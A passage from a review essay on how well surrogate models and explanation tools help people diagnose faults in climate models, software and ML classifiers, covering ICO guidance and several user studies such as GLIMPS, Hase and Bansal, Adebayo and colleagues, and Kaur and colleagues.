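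Case reports can't show how often surrogate models succeed in diagnosing a fault. Researchers are more likely to write up an investigation that found something, so readers can't tell from the published cases how many others found nothing. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to choose a set of faults in advance and report the result for every one.

The FAMOUS case also lacks a comparison with a simpler method. Other scientists had noted in 2008 that the model's Amazon wasn't wet enough, and a plot of temperature against rainfall shows that it was too warm, so an expert could have suspected the climate without an emulator. The emulator added an estimate of how much forest the faulty climate removed. That is useful for deciding what to repair first, but this case can't show whether the modellers would have chosen differently without it.

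Business pipelines also differ from climate models in ways that make the method harder to apply. The climate model FAMOUS stays the same between runs, and its users can choose the settings. A retailer may retrain its demand model while an analyst is still studying last month's version, and the analyst can't observe how customers would have behaved last November if one thing had been different.

### What the UK regulator asks for

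An organisation that makes an automated decision about a person may have to explain it, whether or not such evidence exists. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance on this with the Alan Turing Institute. *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021) dates the guidance to May 2020. According to the ICO's *Part 2*, the guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code.

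The ICO still publishes the guidance on explanation, but its pages now carry a notice about a change in the law. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 UK law has allowed fully automated decisions with significant effects more widely, provided that organisations apply safeguards. The ICO issued separate draft guidance on those decisions on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May.

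The ICO's position on surrogates lies between Rudin's and their defenders'. In *Task 3*, it advises organisations to prefer readable models when they process data about people's behaviour or social characteristics. Organisations that use an opaque model should have considered the risks and have tools that explain it well enough for the purpose. The ICO warns that these tools are often "imperfect approximations" or simpler surrogates, and that relying on them too heavily may mislead. It suggests making fidelity the main goal. In *Annexe 3*, it recommends surrogate models for finding faults and improving a model, and notes that they can help expose bias.

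This is sensible advice, but *Task 3* sets no threshold for adequate fidelity and doesn't require a test on unusual cases, where surrogates are most likely to fail. It is also mainly about single models, since by a system's component parts the ICO means features, parameters and interactions, not separate services run by different teams or companies. A bank that buys a fraud score from another company could follow the advice for its own model and still leave an applicant unaware of how the score was produced.

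Under the ICO's checklist, organisations should also recognise that a surrogate won't fully explain an opaque model, and make that limitation clear to the staff who use the model and the people whose cases it decides.

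## Studies of people who use surrogate explanations

A warning that a surrogate is imperfect helps only if people can use its explanations properly. To test this, some researchers give people explanations and ask them to predict what the system will do in a new case, such as how many fans it would order if delivery took five weeks. Others plant a fault and ask people to find it. Many only ask people how confident or satisfied they feel.

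Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. An operator with a chart of past orders could predict next week's order well but fail to notice that the demand model had treated a school's single purchase as a trend. The operator might also feel equally confident about both tasks.

### Debugging a slow program

The closest test of Lawrence's idea comes from ordinary software. In *On Debugging the Performance of Configurable Software Systems*, Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022) gave developers surrogates of a complex program and measured how long they took to find a bug. The programs they studied have dozens of options, and some combinations make the programs run far more slowly than they should.

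Their surrogate is a performance-influence model, a formula that predicts a program's running time from its options. In the formula 8·A·B + 5·C, each letter is 1 if that option is on and 0 if it is off. Turning on C adds five seconds. Turning on A and B together adds eight, but turning on only one of them adds nothing.

The researchers first watched 19 developers, 14 graduate students and five professional engineers, work without the surrogate. The developers had to explain why Density Converter, an image-conversion program with about 49,000 lines of code and 22 options, ran slowly with one user's settings. All had experience with this kind of problem. The researchers had planted a bug in the code for one option. On request, they supplied running times and profiles of where the program spent its time.

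None of the 19 developers finished in 50 minutes. In the first 25 minutes, only 10 identified the option responsible for the slowdown, and none found any of the methods (named blocks of code) it slowed down. The researchers then told everyone the option and the methods, but still nobody traced how the option caused the slowdown.

Velez and colleagues then built a tool called GLIMPS to supply the missing information. It starts with a formula for the whole program. For the database Berkeley DB, their example in seconds is

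$$\text{time} = 4.6 + 54.7\,D\,T + 8.9\,E + 3.5\,P,$$

where $D$, $T$, $E$ and $P$ stand for the options Duplicates, Transactions, Evict and Temporary. If a user turns on the first three, the predicted time rises from 4.6 seconds to 68.2, and 54.7 seconds of the increase come from Duplicates and Transactions together. Shapley values would credit each of these two options with 27.35 seconds. The formula is more useful to a developer, because it shows that turning off either option would remove the whole 54.7.

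GLIMPS also has a formula for each method. In the example, 42.9 of the 54.7 seconds come from the method Cursor.put, 10.3 from FileManager.read, and 1.5 from a third method. The tool then compares profiles from a fast and a slow configuration, which can show that a method runs only in the slow one. Finally, it uses program slicing, a technique that finds the code through which one point in a program can affect another. This traces a path from where the program loads an option to the method that the option slows down.

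Five months after the first study, eight of the original developers used GLIMPS to look for a different planted bug in Density Converter. All eight explained it correctly in under 19 minutes. They had seen the program before, though, and the second bug may have been easier.

The next test avoided both problems. Twelve other graduate students looked for the cause of a bug in Berkeley DB, which has more than 150,000 lines of code and over 30 options. The bug appeared only when two specific options were both on. Eight students had GLIMPS, and all found the cause in under 25 minutes. The other four had a simple plugin that supplied profiles and running times, and none found it in 60 minutes.

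Velez and colleagues limited the control group to four students because they expected its members to struggle and fail. That is a very small group, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If four of the twelve students had been going to fail with either tool, the chance of a random draw putting exactly those four in the control group would be 1 in 495.

### How much of the benefit came from the surrogates

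These tests show that GLIMPS as a whole helped, but they can't show how much the formulas contributed, because nobody used the formulas alone. The first study suggests that the formulas alone wouldn't have been enough. After 25 minutes, the researchers gave a hint containing the same information as the formulas, and still nobody finished in the remaining time.

The formulas probably did help with the earlier part of the task. Without GLIMPS, only three of the eight developers who took part in both studies of Density Converter found the responsible option within 25 minutes, and none found the slow methods. With GLIMPS, all eight found both in a few minutes. The formulas also give developers the two inputs that the slicing tool requires, the option to start from and the method to end at.

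If developers need both the formulas and the tracing tools to finish in time, the benefit behaves like the term 8·A·B, and dividing it between the two would be fairly arbitrary. A more useful experiment would give some developers only the formulas and others only the tracing tools.

GLIMPS's formulas also had an advantage over many emulators, because Velez and colleagues built them with software that analyses the program's code as well as measuring its speed. An emulator fitted only to options and total running times could have supplied the formula for the whole program, but not those for individual methods. The formulas pointed developers towards the planted bugs, so these studies don't show how long a developer would follow a surrogate that pointed to the wrong option.

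### Reaching the bug without recognising it

Weber, Mailach and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Debugging as Episodes*, watched 12 professional developers look for a bug in Density Converter, apparently the same one that GLIMPS users had found in under 19 minutes. The program divides a picture's width and height by an option called fraction when it should multiply them by it. With the option set to 0.5, a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture should shrink to 500 by 500, but it grows to 2,000 by 2,000, so the program calculates sixteen times as many pixels as it should.

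The developers worked in virtual reality, where they could arrange windows of code around themselves and the researchers could see what they were reading. They had the user's settings, the name of the slow method, and a map of the calls leading to it, but no surrogate. The study had no control group.

All 12 developers reached the faulty code within about 35 minutes, but only seven recognised the bug. The other five overlooked it or drew the wrong conclusion. Many experiments with planted faults count a method as successful when it identifies the right component, which is a problem because a developer can look at the right code and still not see what is wrong with it.

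Comparing these seven successes out of 12 with the eight out of eight for GLIMPS can't isolate the effect of the surrogate, because the GLIMPS users already knew the program and didn't have to work in a headset.

Weber and colleagues studied which debugging strategies worked. Every developer mixed several strategies, and successful and unsuccessful developers did much the same things. The researchers then divided each session into episodes by the developer's goal. Exploring the program and searching for specific information took up more than 80% of the time. All seven successful developers moved from searching to reasoning about the program's behaviour just before they identified the bug.

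The researchers also describe episodes of aimlessness, in which a developer had run out of ideas and scrolled through code without a goal. They say that entering such an episode nearly always indicates failure, but three of the seven developers who succeeded had at least one, as did all five who failed.

Weber and colleagues recorded developers stating or testing a hypothesis 79 times, but accepting or rejecting one only eight times. The setup excluded strategies that involve running the program repeatedly, which may be why so many hypotheses went unresolved. With an emulator to predict how a different fraction would change the running time, developers could have tested some of them in seconds. The researchers recommend that debugging tools focus on the stage before a developer has a clear hypothesis, which is also where GLIMPS's formulas seem to have helped most.

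### Predicting a model's answers

People who understand how a model behaves should be able to predict its answers to new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates and two neural networks. One network judged whether a film review was positive, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they saw a case with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

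The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula around one case, and Anchor finds a rule that nearly always gives the model's answer near that case. Their prototype method shows a similar known example, and their decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the answer. The fifth, a composite, combines all four. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, and their average rating of each explanation out of 7.

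| Explanation | Film reviews: change | Film reviews: rating | Census records: change | Census records: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | 4.78 | +11.25 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | 3.86 | +5.01 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | 4.45 | +1.68 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | 3.85 | +5.27 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.80 | 4.47 | +0.33 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's improvement on census records was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method improved predictions about altered cases by 9.53 points, which was also significant.

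Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME's benefit on census records is plausible, but the test needs to be repeated with more people. The students also saw the same examples and questions twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may have contributed. The small changes for most methods suggest that practice didn't help much.

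One of the failures shows why a local surrogate may not help a reader predict the model's output. The model had judged a review of a "bittersweet" film positive. The altered copy replaced three words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", and the model judged it negative. LIME's explanation of the original included all three words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so a student who relied on those weights would have expected the judgment to stay the same. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students gave the right answer only 7 times out of 13.

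The ratings didn't show which explanations would help. LIME received the highest rating for film reviews but raised accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal estimated that rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction about an altered review. That range is consistent with a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to use ratings instead of a test.

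A similar gap appeared in an experiment with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports how well 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanation of its first answer. (The model writes this explanation about itself, so it isn't a surrogate.) With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

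The explanations led to about 15 more correct predictions across 700 questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, on questions that changed the context, and fell from 56% to 54% on questions written by GPT-3.5. People also became much surer of their predictions.

### Finding a false cue without a warning

An operator investigating a strange order usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When they added the cue to pictures from other categories, a faulty classifier switched to the category linked to the cue more than 85% of the time.

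In the main experiment with people, 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some reliant on a false cue. The researchers warned half the groups that false cues were possible. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions, and then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings.

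| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the picture | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty classifier. Concept scores measure how much a classifier relies on ideas the user chose in advance, so someone has to suspect a false cue before the method can test for it.

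Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. This is fair if "effective" means that people rejected the faulty classifier, but the explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw any of the three types of explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. However, people who saw influential training pictures were just as doubtful about the sound classifier.

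The researchers also examined the explanations without participants. Highlighting methods picked out the hospital tag when it was in the picture and the classifier relied on it, but they also tended to pick it out when a sound classifier ignored it. An auditor using these methods could raise a false alarm about a sound classifier, and could still miss a faulty one if none of the pictures examined contained the cue it relied on.

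None of the methods in this experiment was a surrogate. Adebayo and colleagues note that LIME had earlier shown that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is easy to see and name, but none of the methods they tested worked reliably when the cue was a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It measures how much explanations of faulty and sound models differ, and its subtitle suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues. People need such a difference to notice the fault, but measuring one doesn't show that they will notice it.

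### Misreading the charts

Experts also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census records, after planting several common problems in the data. Six participants received a readable model that makes predictions by adding up one curve per input, and five received SHAP's charts of a less readable model.

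Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| A model trained on data from 1994 may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
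| Missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Participants could recognise the first two problems largely from general experience. Spotting the other four depended more on reading the charts carefully, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities.

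The altered ages show how a correct chart can mislead. The researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at exactly that age, and the chart accurately showed the spike. One participant wrote that they were "not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. The participant took the spike as a fact about incomes instead of a sign of bad data.

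Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The second group had less confidence in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly, even though its training data contained the planted problems.

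People who used the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, reported less mental effort, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models. But the study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether either tool was better than ordinary checks of the data.

People can also design explanations to exploit this kind of trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in *How do I fool you?* that a misleading surrogate can greatly increase experts' trust in a model.

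### Comparing the designs

The studies with the most realistic tasks had few participants, and those with many participants used simpler tasks.

| Study | People | What they worked on | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, Berkeley DB | 12 | A whole program | Four people with profiles and running times | Finding a planted bug |
| Weber and colleagues | 12 | A whole program | None | Finding a planted bug |
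| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Single models | The same people before they saw explanations | Predicting answers |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | 28 | One language model | Predictions without explanations | Predicting answers, and confidence |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 | Single image classifiers | People who saw only predictions | Willingness to recommend |
| Kaur and colleagues, first study | 11 | Single models and their data | Two tools, with no group lacking one | Noticing planted problems |
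| Kaur and colleagues, survey | 197 | Single models and their data | Scrambled charts | Reading accuracy, confidence and willingness to deploy |

Only the Berkeley DB experiment combined a large working program, a planted fault and a separate control group. Its results were also the most favourable to surrogates. Its participants could open the code and check the formulas against it, whereas people in the other experiments mostly had to judge a model from the explanation alone. This could explain much of the difference in results, though the developers' experience and the tracing tools may also have helped.

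Many recent studies still measure opinions. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025), a review, lists one study of 46 people that compared their preferences and trust, and another of 42 that measured usefulness, satisfaction and trustworthiness. In an exception, 27 students and young engineers made decisions with several aids, including a rule-based surrogate, and the researchers recorded their accuracy and speed. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a test of explanation software, including SHAP, on ten novices and ten experts. Everyone received the same three explanations, either one at a time or together, and the researchers measured usability and satisfaction. This design can help improve the software, but it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault.

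According to the introduction to *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), there is limited evidence that explanations help people identify a model's errors. Some researchers hope that chat assistants will help, since users can ask them follow-up questions about a model. In early studies, people were more satisfied with these assistants than with fixed dashboards and found information faster, but no study had directly tested whether the assistants made people better at finding errors.

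There is even less evidence about pipelines of trained models. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which machine-learning experts concentrated on the pipeline and its intermediate outputs, while other participants preferred a global surrogate. This suggests that different users would want different views of the buying system, but it doesn't show that they would make better diagnoses with the view they prefer.

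In the two studies of whole programs, the components were ordinary code that every participant could read. An operator of the buying system would also have to deal with trained models that nobody can read and other teams' services. The people who corrected the photo-captioning pipeline for Nushi and colleagues worked on trained models, but without a surrogate. There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which people used linked emulators to find a fault in a chain of trained models or AI agents.
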